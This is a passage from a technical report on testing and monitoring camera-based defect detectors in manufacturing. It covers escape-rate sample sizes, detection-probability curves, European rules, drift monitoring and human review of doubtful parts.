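The plant wants a detector with an escape rate of p or worse to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting the expression to 0.05 or less and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A detector that passes has shown with 95% confidence that its escape rate is below p. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

| Escape limit | Defects needed, with no misses | Parts that contain them, at one defect per 1,000 |
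|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The example line makes 299,000 parts in three days, but inspectors must find the defects among them before the test can start, which takes 415 hours at 5 seconds a part. Any defects they overlook are left out of the test. Those are probably hard for the camera too, so the test overstates the share of defects the detector catches. The false-reject rate is easier to test. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 598 good parts without a false reject, which the line makes in minutes.

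A test that allows no misses can also reject a good detector. A detector with a true escape rate of 0.1%, one-tenth of a 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299 defects and failing the test. Testing on more defects and allowing a few misses reduces this risk to the supplier without weakening the buyer's protection.

| Defects tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 0.1% escapes | At 0.5% | At 1% |
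|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The buyer and supplier have to agree on the test plan in advance. A detector with a 1% escape rate has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. If the supplier retunes the detector on the parts it missed and repeats the test with the same parts, a pass is very weak evidence of reliability.

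Testing five conditions separately takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 defects. The plant needs that many when the condition belongs to the part, such as a product variant or a new batch of material. When the condition is a lamp setting, the plant can run the same 299 defective parts at each setting, which saves parts but not time. But if those defects are unusually easy to detect, all five results will be too good.

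### What counts as a separate defect

The formula assumes that each part provides new information. Ten photographs of one scratch do not meet this assumption, because a detector that finds the scratch once will probably find it again.

A dataset can contain far more images than real defects. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find cracks in a steel pipe weld from ultrasonic scans. The pipe contained three real cracks, and software copied their signals to other places and weakened them to imitate smaller cracks. This produced 20,000 training images and a separate test set of 200, of which 86 showed cracks. The network found all 86 and raised no false alarms.

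If the 86 images were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 3.4% of such cracks. If only the three original cracks count, the limit is 63%. The correct limit is somewhere between the two, because the copies differ in strength and background but not in the shape of the crack. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a standard from the US body ASTM asks for 30 cracks, and they don't expect their network to work on cracks in general.

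Natural defects can repeat each other as well. A blocked nozzle may leave nearly the same mark on 20 parts before anyone cleans it. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent defects that a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of defects in each cluster, and ρ is how strongly the results within a cluster agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 299 defects in clusters of 20 and ρ = 0.5, n_eff is about 28. If the detector catches all 299, the test supports an escape limit of roughly 10%, rather than the 1% it would support if the results were independent.

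The result also applies only to the conditions in the sample, because the calculation assumes that the test defects are a random draw from all the defects the detector will meet. A perfect score on defects from Osram's first three days would have given no evidence of how the detector would perform on welds with two beads.

### Test parts with known defects

Plants that can't wait for enough natural defects build up a stock of seeded parts, which have known defects and are mixed in with good parts. A microscope or functional test confirms each defect before the parts go through the station at full speed. Each seeded part needs a mark so that it doesn't reach a customer, and the mark must be outside the camera's view so that the model doesn't learn it.

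A detector's escape rate depends strongly on the mix of defect types. If a detector catches every scratch but misses 10% of cracks, its escape rate is 5% in a test with equal numbers of each. On a line where only 2% of defects are cracks, the rate is 0.2%, but it rises if a worn tool starts to produce more cracks. Reporting a separate rate for each type avoids this problem, but each type that needs its own 1% limit then requires 299 examples.

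Copying defects by software, as in the pipe-weld study, is cheaper than making defective parts. Virkkunen and colleagues also copied crack-free sections to new places so that the network couldn't succeed by detecting the editing. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) adds that simulated images can cover inspection variables that experiments have left out mainly because of cost. Simulation is a good way to find weak spots, but it includes only the effects its makers thought of, so the final test still needs real parts.

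### Repeatability and agreement

Manufacturers routinely check whether a gauge gives the same reading twice. For instruments that measure a length, this leads to an established figure, the measurement uncertainty. VDI (2020), the German engineers' association, notes that vision systems that only sort parts have no equally established figure. Plants can still run an agreement study of the kind they use for pass/fail gauges:

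1. Experts choose a set of parts, including many borderline ones, and agree on the right verdict for each.
2. The station judges every part several times. Operators unload and reload the part between passes.
3. Engineers compare the verdicts with one another and with the experts' verdicts.

Reloading the part matters because a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same stored image. Variation comes from how the part sits, the lighting and vibration, so running the software twice on saved images misses most of the variation the study should measure.

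Unstable verdicts let more defective parts escape. If 5% of defective parts are borderline and the station rejects each of these only 60% of the time, they add 2 percentage points to the escape rate.

Engineers often summarize agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose experts judge 20 parts in a set defective and 80 good, and the station rejects 17 of the defective parts and 3 of the good ones. Then p_o is 0.94. The experts and the station each reject 20% of the parts, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and κ is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.81. Many users would call that good agreement, yet 15% of the defective parts escaped. A gauge study is useful for finding an unstable fixture or an unclear standard, but it can't replace the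 escape test.

### Probability of detection

A single escape rate hides the fact that large defects are usually easier to find than small ones. Non-destructive testing, which examines structures for flaws without damaging them, deals with this by plotting the probability of detection against the size of the flaw. A common form of the curve is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ ln(a)

where p is the probability of detection and a is the size of the flaw. Testers record whether the method found each flaw of known size, then choose the β₀ and β₁ that fit the results best.

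The usual summary of a detection method's reliability is the flaw size that it finds with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. If all the test flaws are about the same size, detecting 29 out of 29 is enough to meet this standard. Fitting a curve of detection probability against flaw size uses the data more efficiently, because flaws of every size contribute to the fit. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) describes the 90% and 95% targets as best practice, but traces them to a 1979 source that described their basis as arbitrary.

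The target of 90% detection at a stated flaw size is weak for most production lines, because it allows 10% of flaws of that size to escape. Inspectors have later chances to find a crack in an aircraft or bridge, and the crack grows in the meantime, but a part on a production line may pass the camera only once.

### A detection curve for cracks in bridges

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a camera-based network in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*. They had 6,163 photographs from routine bridge inspections. In 239 of them, an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel, so its true size was known. They kept these 239 for the test and used most of the others for training.

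At the threshold they chose, the network missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. The fitted curve was

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −1.890 + 0.858 ln(a)

with a in millimetres. They compared it with two published curves for human inspectors. One comes from a recommendation by the certification company DNV GL, and the other from a US field study by Campbell and colleagues. The table gives values calculated from the three formulas.

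| Crack length | Network | Inspectors (DNV GL) | Inspectors (Campbell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Length found with 90% probability | 117 mm | 372 mm | 139 mm |

The network does better than both groups of inspectors for cracks up to about 150 mm long. Campbell's test cracks were all shorter than that, so its value for 300 mm is an extrapolation. The 117 mm is a best estimate, so the length that meets the 95% confidence requirement must be greater. On the same curve, the network would reach 99% detection only for cracks almost 2 metres long.

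Several features of the test probably favour the network. Inspectors had already found every crack in it, so it includes none of the cracks that people overlook. The pen marks may have helped, because some training images also contain them. Kompanets and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold using the test images. A plant that tests a detector on parts its own inspectors have rejected and marked would face the same problems.

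The study's most useful result for a factory concerns image resolution. Kompanets and colleagues added r, the number of pixels per millimetre, to the model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −3.446 + 0.881 ln(a) + 1.058 ln(r)

Resolution depends on the distance d to the crack and on the angle θ that one pixel covers:

r = 1 / (θd)

Moving a camera with θ = 0.000125 radians from 3 metres to 1 metre away raises r from 2.7 to 8 pixels per millimetre. By the formula, this reduces the crack length found with 90% probability from about 186 mm to 50 mm. A sensor with more pixels over the same view may help less than the formula implies, because the software resizes every picture to 1,500 pixels on its longer side before passing it to the network.

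An inspection station could add light level or part position to the curve in the same way, to measure how quickly detection worsens towards the edge of the operating range. Without these terms, one curve can hide large differences. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023), which fitted detection curves to a network for X-ray images, notes that each point averages over different objects, defect locations and defect shapes. Size may also be the wrong measure, since a long, faint scratch can be harder to see than a short, deep one.

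To turn a curve into an escape rate, the plant also has to know what sizes of defect it makes, because a detector that performs well on one plant's defects can perform poorly on another's. Kompanets and colleagues simulated bridge inspections to calculate what share of the total crack length each method would miss. When cracks averaged 37 mm, with a standard deviation equal to the average, the network missed 20% and the two groups of inspectors missed 34% and 43%. When cracks averaged 372 mm, the network missed 4%, between the inspectors' 2% and 9%.

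### Comparison with human inspectors

Pharmaceutical plants often accept a machine if it does at least as well as the people it replaces. The client in the vial project set this condition and supplied a Knapp kit, which is a set of good and defective products. The kit is named after a procedure in which inspectors judge each container many times to measure how often they reject each defect. The machine then has to match those rejection rates.

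Inspecting each of the 141 defective vial strips ten times produces 1,410 verdicts. These are useful for judging repeatability, but the sample for estimating the escape rate is still 141 strips. The machine misjudged about five of them, so the true escape rate could be as high as 7%. Ferrari and colleagues report only point estimates and leave confidence intervals to a later analysis.

Whether a detector is as good as an inspector also depends on which inspector it is compared with. In an earlier trial that Virkkunen and colleagues describe, people on an ultrasonic inspection course each judged 150 images. The best could reliably find cracks 1 mm deep, by the 90% and 95% rule, while the weakest needed 3.5 to 4 mm. For the comparison with the network, three experienced inspectors scored 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm. They raised between 2 and 36 false alarms, according to *Deep learning in automated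 ultrasonic NDE* (2021), a review of the field. The network's 0.9 mm is the depth of the smallest crack in the test. The network missed no cracks, so Virkkunen and colleagues had to add 30 invented misses at zero depth to fit a curve.

In a fair comparison, the detector and the inspectors examine the same parts, and the result depends on the parts where they disagree. If the detector catches eight defects that the inspectors missed and misses four that they caught, this is only weak evidence that it is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the detector would still occur 19% of the time.

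Matching the inspectors may not be enough. If they miss a quarter of the defects of a certain type, a detector that misses the same share will match them but exceed a 1% limit on missed defects. It is best to require the detector to match the inspectors and also meet an absolute limit. If people will keep working with the detector, the plant should test the two together. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with a vision system's help and 60% without it.

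### Shadow running

In shadow running, the detector inspects live production while another method still makes the decisions. This exposes the detector to the dirt, vibration and timing problems that a set of test parts may leave out. Osram discovered its weld network's failures at this stage.

In a shadow run, engineers should fix the model, threshold and camera settings first, then count only parts made afterwards. If they change any of these settings, the count should start again. Inspectors shouldn't see the detector's results, so that their own judgments stay independent.

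Suppose that over three days the inspectors find 240 defects and the detector finds 285, with 236 on both lists. The detector missed 4 of the inspectors' 240, or 1.7%, though a true rate of almost 4% would be compatible with that result. If the two make their mistakes independently, the total number of defects is about

240 × 285 / 236 ≈ 290

The two lists together contain 289 defects, so only about one is missing from both. In practice, a defect that is hard to find for one list is often hard to find for the other, so the real number missed is probably higher.

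Random checks of parts the detector accepted can reveal shared misses, but only slowly. With one defect per 1,000 parts and a 1% escape rate, about one accepted part in 100,000 is defective. Showing that no more than one in 100,000 is defective takes about 300,000 random checks without finding a defect. Checking parts that scored just below the threshold finds near misses much faster. Some random checks are still necessary, because a model can score an unfamiliar defect far below the threshold.

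Three days of shadow running would produce enough defects on the example line but would show little of the variation the detector has to handle. The run should include new material batches, tool changes, cleaning, every shift and every product variant. About two weeks would have exposed the rise in escapes at Siemens. Osram would have needed a month to see the double beads, and a run that covers a change of season would have to be longer.

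Manual inspection on the example line costs about €4,170 a day, so each month of waiting (21 working days) delays up to €88,000 of savings. A plant can limit the delay by handing the most stable product over to the detector first and keeping inspectors on the others.

### Acceptance guidelines for machine vision

The VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 series, a set of machine vision guidelines from three German industry bodies, gives buyers and suppliers a common procedure. Part 3 covers the acceptance of systems that sort parts into classes. According to GlobalSpec (2017), its scope includes properties other than correct sorting, such as the delay before a result and insensitivity to dirt.

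Part 3.1 deals with the sorting itself. VDI describes four procedures:

- an acceptance decision based on an agreed set of sample parts
- a hypothesis test, with a sampling plan that fixes the number of parts and the number of errors allowed
- an analysis of how clearly the system separates the classes
- an analysis of the distributions of the measured features

The sample set and the hypothesis test use only the detector's verdicts. The other two methods use the numbers behind those verdicts, so they can need fewer test parts. For example, if defective parts have an average score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 lies three standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 0.13% of defects escape, and a few dozen parts are enough for a rough estimate. This small sample is enough only because of the assumption about the curve, and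 the defects that cause trouble are unfamiliar ones that would not fit it, such as a defect that scores 0.2.

The guideline applies to systems whose classification limits stay constant. VDI calls it unsuitable for adaptive systems, which change their own classification during use. A plant that lets its detector keep learning therefore can't rely on an acceptance test done at installation. A revised draft of Part 2, the guide to writing specifications, appeared in May 2024. Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* reports that the draft brings the acceptance rules into the specification. The buyer and supplier then have to agree on the test before the supplier builds anything.

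Agreeing on a threshold rule in advance is good practice, but the rule also needs testing. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* sets its threshold from good parts alone, at two standard deviations above their average score. If the scores are normally distributed, this rule should reject about 2.3% of good parts. On images of sterile packaging, the reported accuracy and precision imply that it rejected about 18%. It also missed only 1.7% of defects, compared with 7.8% for a threshold chosen with labelled defects.

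### What European law requires

The law adds little for most inspection stations. Three sets of EU rules could apply, and all three were changing in 2026.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limits, so even the suppliers it covers have to justify their own.

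AI is high-risk mainly if it is for a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure, or is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed what counts as a safety component. Its recitals exclude AI intended solely for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations", among other things. A detector that looks for scratches in paint is therefore outside Article 15. One that looks for cracks in brake parts is harder to classify because its purpose may be to protect people. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* treats inspection of the highest-risk medical devices as covered, but it predates the amendment.

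The amendment also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines sold in the EU. An inspection station with a gripper and a conveyor must be safe for people nearby, whatever software it runs. The rules for AI concern safety functions. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift that uses AI to detect people and brake. A camera that stops a robot when someone reaches into the cell would be similar, but a camera that only sorts parts would not.

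Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's full high-risk rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards made under the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

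Annex 22 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice is the most relevant of the three to inspection, but it applies only to medicines and their active substances. It would naturally cover the vial station. The annex was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The software company Scilife reports that European inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of that year. Until Annex 22 takes effect, Annex 11, a general 2011 text on computerised systems, governs such stations.

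For critical uses, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input. It would bar generative AI and models that keep learning. After companies asked for more freedom, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess these limits and held a workshop on them in mid-2026, which GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* announced. A frozen detector with a locked threshold should satisfy this part of the draft.

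| Rules | Inspection systems covered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Those with a safety function in a regulated product, or in a listed high-risk use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | All stations sold as machines, for the safety of people; AI requirements only for safety functions | Applies from January 2027; AI requirements due by August 2028 |
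| GMP Annex 22 | Those used to make medicines and active substances | Draft |

For an ordinary quality station, the purchase contract therefore has to set the standard. It should specify the operating range, the error limits, how many independent defects the test must include and how many misses are allowed, so that both sides can tell from the result whether the detector has passed.

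## How is reliability maintained in operation?

An acceptance test shows how the station performed on the day of the test. After that, lamps dim, tools wear and suppliers change their materials, so the plant has to keep checking that the detector meets its limits. By then, the inspectors whose verdicts served as labels have usually moved to other work.

### The missing labels

Once a detector replaces manual inspection, only the parts it rejects are re-checked and given new labels. The re-check station counts the good parts among them, so a rise in false rejects becomes obvious within hours. Accepted parts move on to the next process, as Pfab and Rothering describe for circuit boards, and nobody records which were defective.

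The number of confirmed defects is a weak indicator that a detector is missing more of them. On the example line, with 100 defective parts among 100,000 a day, a detector with a 1% escape rate catches 99 defects a day. If the escape rate rises to 10%, it catches 90. The daily count varies by about 10 by chance, so the drop takes about 11 days to reach three standard deviations, and about 110 defective parts escape in that time. Even then, the lower count could mean either that the detector has got worse or that production has improved.

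### Audits and reference parts

A random audit supplies some of the missing labels. If inspectors re-examine 1% of the accepted parts, about 1,000 a day, they need 1.4 hours at 5 seconds a part. On average, the audit finds one in every 100 escaped defects. Finding the first one takes about 100 days at a 1% escape rate and ten days at 10%, or longer if the inspectors overlook some defects. An audit of this size can reveal a collapse in performance but is too slow to detect a modest decline.

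Reference parts reveal equipment problems faster. An operator runs a few parts with known verdicts through the station at the start of each shift. Suppose ten of them are defective, and a change makes the detector miss one in five such defects. If the misses are independent, the detector has an 89% chance of accepting at least one defective part. Scores can reveal a problem earlier than verdicts. If a reference scratch normally scores 0.80 against a threshold of 0.50 and now scores 0.60, the detector still rejects it, but the margin above the threshold has shrunk by two-thirds.

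Reference parts can't reveal a problem that none of them contains, such as the double weld beads at Osram. To notice changes that nobody anticipated, the plant has to monitor images from ordinary production. Erkinov suggests a simple form of this for carpets, which is to investigate any sudden change in the share of material the detector flags. This takes almost no effort, but it mainly reveals changes in false rejects, because real defects are too rare to change that share much.

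### A control chart for images

After the first weld network failed on images unlike its training data, Mascha drew up four requirements for a system that has to run for years:

- Verifiable: staff can see whether the model is still able to judge the current images.
- Repairable: when the equipment is at fault, an operator can fix it and knows which settings are correct.
- Optimizable: when conditions have changed for good, the plant has an efficient way to improve the model.
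- Explainable: when the model makes a mistake, an operator can see why.

He then built a monitor around the classifier, using statistical process control. Factories have long used this method to watch measurements such as electrical current. Software averages the measurement over a batch of parts and raises an alarm when the average leaves its normal range. An image consists of thousands of pixel values, so the monitor first has to reduce it to one number. The full system works in six steps:

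1. A second network redraws each image from the classifier's internal description of it. The difference between the original and the redrawn image is the distance d, which is small for images like the training data.
2. If d exceeds a fixed limit for single images, the station rejects the part as unfamiliar and stores the image for an expert to label.
3. The software averages d over a batch and compares the result with a control limit.
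4. If the average is too high, an operator or the software corrects the camera settings.
5. If that fails, staff look for a physical cause, such as a dirty lens or a change in the material.
6. If nobody can remove the cause, engineers retrain the classifier with the stored images.

While the cause is unknown, the plant also has to hold back parts whose verdicts may be wrong. The control limit for the batch average is

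limit = μ + kσ

where μ is the mean distance on the training images, σ is the standard deviation of the batch averages, and k is usually between 3 and 6. If μ is 0.20, σ is 0.01 and k is 6, the alarm sounds at 0.26. Larger batches make the average steadier. If the images vary independently, four times as many images per batch halve σ, but the software then has to wait longer for each batch to fill.

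The average responds much more to drift than to defects because a dimmer lamp changes every image in a batch, whereas a defect affects about one part in 1,000. Using the training images as the reference also prevents slow drift from shifting the limit. If the software compared each week only with the previous one, a lamp could gradually lose half its light without triggering an alarm.

Retraining comes last because it is expensive and can hide the real fault. If a smeared lens blurs fine scratches, engineers can teach the model to treat blurred images as normal, but the scratches will stay invisible until the lens is cleaned.

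### What the distance can and can't detect

Mascha tested the limit for single images on the 7,000 weld pictures from a second camera. The distance separated them from familiar pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.662 for the classifier's confidence. At the chosen limit, the monitor flagged all the unfamiliar pictures but also about 4% of the familiar ones. On the example line, that would mean 4,000 extra parts to check a day, or 22 hours of work. A higher limit would reduce this number, and the distances for the two cameras differ enough to allow it.

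New content may be much harder to detect than a new camera. In another test, the classifier learned only the handwritten digits 3 to 9, and the monitor then had to flag 0, 1 and 2 as unfamiliar. It flagged 17.5% of them, while using the classifier's confidence instead flagged 66.6%. Mascha attributes the poor result to the digits' simplicity, which makes them too easy for the second network to redraw. A new type of weld defect is also new content in an otherwise familiar picture, so the test with the second camera doesn't show how often the monitor would detect one.

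### Simulated drift on weld images

Mascha's test on randomly distorted weld images also included runs with repairs. The distortion changed from one batch of 50 images to the next, and each repair reset it to zero. The table gives the class-averaged accuracy, which is the same measure as the balanced accuracy in the Siemens experiment.

| When repairs took place | Repairs | Class-averaged accuracy | Defective welds missed |
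|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.635 | 46.3% |
| On a fixed schedule | 4 | 0.849 | 24.7% |
| When the distance passed its limit | 4 | 0.962 | 7.5% |
| On a fixed schedule | 14 | 0.930 | 13.1% |
| When the classifier's confidence passed its limit | 14 | 0.962 | 7.4% |
| After every batch | 147 | 0.965 | 6.9% |
| No drift | – | 0.971 | 5.6% |

Four well-timed repairs helped more than 14 scheduled ones and almost as much as 147. The confidence-based monitor kept accuracy as high as the distance-based monitor did, but triggered more than three times as many repairs.

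The simulation overstates the benefit of monitoring because every simulated repair was instant and perfect, whereas a technician who cleans a real lens may also knock the camera out of position. It also included only drift that a repair could undo. Even without drift, the classifier missed 5.6% of defective welds, so no monitor could have enabled it to meet a 1% escape limit.

A large distance shows that the images have changed, but not necessarily that the classifier is making more mistakes. In a separate test, distance correlated more strongly with the amount of distortion than the classifier's confidence did (0.67 against 0.36). Confidence detected drops in accuracy better (an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.67), although both AUROCs varied widely between runs. A plant could therefore record both, using distance to find changes in the equipment and confidence to judge how urgent they are.

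Automatic correction of the camera settings worked less well. The software tried up to 50 settings and looked for the one with the smallest average distance. With 20 images per setting, it recovered at least 95% of the original accuracy in only 37% of the weld runs. Mascha acknowledges that at a real station each trial would also take time, the software might not control the lamp or the part holder, and no setting could remove a smear from the lens. He suggests using "golden samples", reference parts whose correct distance is known, to make calibration easier.

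### A year at the weld station

At Osram's plant, the monitor shares most of its network with the classifier, so both can run at the speed of the line. The station sends each image and its distance to a database, where staff can search for the most unusual images and send them to experts for labelling. The control chart appears in process-control software, where the plant can use it like any other chart.

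Over about a year, several rounds of labelling and retraining turned a failed project into what Mascha calls a highly reliable system, and Osram planned to extend it to similar lines. He reports that the chart had triggered no unnecessary actions. He doesn't say how many alarms it raised, whether it missed any drift, or what the escape rates were before and after. The plant improved its training data and its monitoring over the same period, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the recovery.

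A simulation suggests that the new labels mattered a great deal. The original classifier had a class-averaged accuracy of 0.796 on a mixture of familiar images and images from the second camera. Retraining with 500 randomly chosen images from the mixture raised this to 0.896, and choosing the 500 by distance raised it to 0.926. But about half of the random images came from the second camera. On a line where unfamiliar images are rare, a random sample would contain few of them, so choosing by distance should help more.

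The station still lacked the fourth requirement, explanation. Mascha proposes showing operators the redrawn image so they can spot features the classifier has ignored, such as the bent electrode. In his examples, heatmaps looked much the same for correct and incorrect classifications, while the redrawn images often differed visibly. He made this comparison himself on a handful of images and didn't test the redrawn images with operators.

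### False alarms from the monitor

A drift monitor, like a detector, can lose its value if staff learn to ignore its alarms. Almost all published false-alarm rates come from simulations, not from inspection lines in operation.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five monitors for 30 simulated days without any drift. The data were census records, not images. One monitor used the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a measurement into bins and compares the share p in each bin of the reference data with the current share q:

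PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

With 50 records a day, this monitor raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records the number fell to 1.6 days, and with 250 to 0.4. Small batches cause false alarms because chance alone leaves some bins too full and others too empty. With ten bins and 50 records, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm limit of 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. It detected up to 90% of the days with real drift. A monitor called MMD raised equally few false alarms but detected almost no drift, so a monitor can't be judged by its false-alarm rate alone. Singh concludes that stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more drift, although the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without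 them.

A fast line collects 200 images within minutes, so small batches are rarely a problem, but it runs so many tests that even a low false-alarm rate produces repeated false alarms. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) sets the control limit of its image monitor to allow about one false alarm per 100 monitoring windows. If each window held 200 parts, the example line would have 500 windows and about five false alarms a day.

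Requiring two alarms in a row is a simple way to reduce false alarms, but it slows the response to real drift. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) gives figures for a line that checks 30 samples an hour against limits of three standard deviations. If the sample averages are independent and follow a normal curve, a single false alarm occurs about every 12.3 hours of production, and two in a row occur about once in 229 production days. If real drift moves the average exactly onto the limit, half the samples exceed it, so a single alarm takes 4 minutes on average and two in a row take 12. Samples from one batch of material often resemble each other, so double false alarms will be more common in practice than calculated.

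Another approach allows repeated testing from the start. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tries. *What Changed?* (2026) avoids this build-up with a method that works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with €1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching €20, however long the betting goes on. Raising the alarm at €20 therefore keeps the total false-alarm risk at or below 5%. In simulations, the method raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift.

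Some alarms detect a real change but prompt the wrong response. For example, if a plant makes more of one part variant, the mix of images changes while the right verdict for each part stays the same. *What Changed?* found that monitors of a model's errors still raised alarms in such cases, and engineers would normally respond by retraining the model.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that is meant to raise an alarm only when a change is likely to harm accuracy. It checks for disagreement between predictive models, so it needs no new labels. The paper reports few false alarms for harmless changes in tests on standard benchmarks and hospital data. For inspection, the main weakness is a defect that all the models miss, because they would all classify the part as good and there would be no disagreement to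 detect.

### Passing doubtful parts to a person

A station can reduce errors by leaving doubtful parts to an inspector. The simplest way is to use two thresholds, for example accepting parts that score below 0.4, rejecting those above 0.6 and sending the rest to the inspector. If 1% of parts fall in between, the example line sends 1,000 a day to the inspector, who needs 5.6 hours to check them at 20 seconds each. If the detector alone would miss five defective parts a day and three of them score between 0.4 and 0.5, the inspector can catch those three, but the station still accepts the other two because they score below 0.4.

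The two thresholds don't catch unfamiliar parts that receive very confident scores, as some did at Osram. The station therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar images, such as measuring how far each image is from the training data.

Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, are developing a system to inspect prints on Philips electric shavers. An anomaly detector first accepts or flags each shaver. A classifier then names the defect on each flagged shaver and estimates its own uncertainty, and the system is meant to pass uncertain cases to a person. Shavers that the detector accepts never reach the classifier, so the system can't catch defects that the detector misses.

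Sapoutzoglou and colleagues compared two ways of measuring uncertainty. One trains five classifiers separately and measures how much they disagree. The other uses a single network in which some parameters vary at random, runs it several times on the same image, and measures how much the answers vary. In a test with two kinds of defect, both methods classified all 16 images correctly, but the single network's measured uncertainty was zero for every image. The researchers attribute this partly to the small test and don't take it as proof that there was no uncertainty.

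On 24 test images covering three kinds of defect, the single network was right 83% of the time and the five classifiers 75%. The test contained no unfamiliar defects, so it can't show whether either method would have sent one to a person. Sapoutzoglou's team hasn't yet evaluated the complete system on live production.

### Keeping a person on every part

At Los Alamos, an inspector still decides on every part, so the missing-label problem doesn't arise. The review tool that Szklarzewski and colleagues built stores each verdict with the location and outline of any defect. The old spreadsheet recorded the verdict but not the exact place that led to it. Engineers can use the tool's records to retrain the model, and supervisors can compare a trainee's decisions with those of an expert.

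This arrangement suits a laboratory that makes small numbers of critical parts, but it would save a high-volume plant little labour. The labels may also repeat the model's mistakes, because inspectors who see its suggestions may look less carefully elsewhere. Judging some parts before seeing the suggestions would reduce this risk. Inspectors had only begun testing the tool, and Szklarzewski and colleagues had not yet measured whether it made inspections faster or more consistent.

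### Occasional checks on a soldering line

A person can also check the work at intervals. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inserts and solders three cables on each electric motor, using a camera-based model to determine when a cable is fully inserted. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. Two stoppages happened because the operator forgot to load cables, which the system could not detect.

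Of the 324 cable connections, two failed, both for the same reason. The cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then snapped in. As it vibrated, it briefly reached the correct position, so the model reported success and the robot stopped pushing. The cable then settled only partly inserted. The operator found both faults during routine checks and corrected each in about 47 seconds. Two failures in 324 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.9%. The run lasted five hours, which is too short to show how months of drift would affect the robot.

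Kim and colleagues added monitoring for eight kinds of fault after this run, so it did not affect the result. The robot now stops only after the model's output has indicated success continuously for half a second. Other checks cover missing cables, poor lighting and foreign objects. In tests with deliberate faults, detection rates ranged from 78% for failed solder joints to 100% for several other faults. These tests included both normal and faulty conditions, but the team doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate.

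An operator still inspects the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. At 159 seconds per motor, the robot makes about five or six in that time, so a fault that the monitoring misses can affect only a few motors before the operator could notice it. An inspection station that makes a decision every second would process hundreds of parts between checks.

### Retraining as a new risk

Retraining can correct errors caused by lasting drift. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), many predictions were off by more than twice the acceptable limit without retraining after a change, and more frequent retraining reduced the errors. That model predicts a numerical quality value, which the plant can compare with a measurement. An inspection station has no such measurement for the parts it accepts, so frequent retraining is riskier there.

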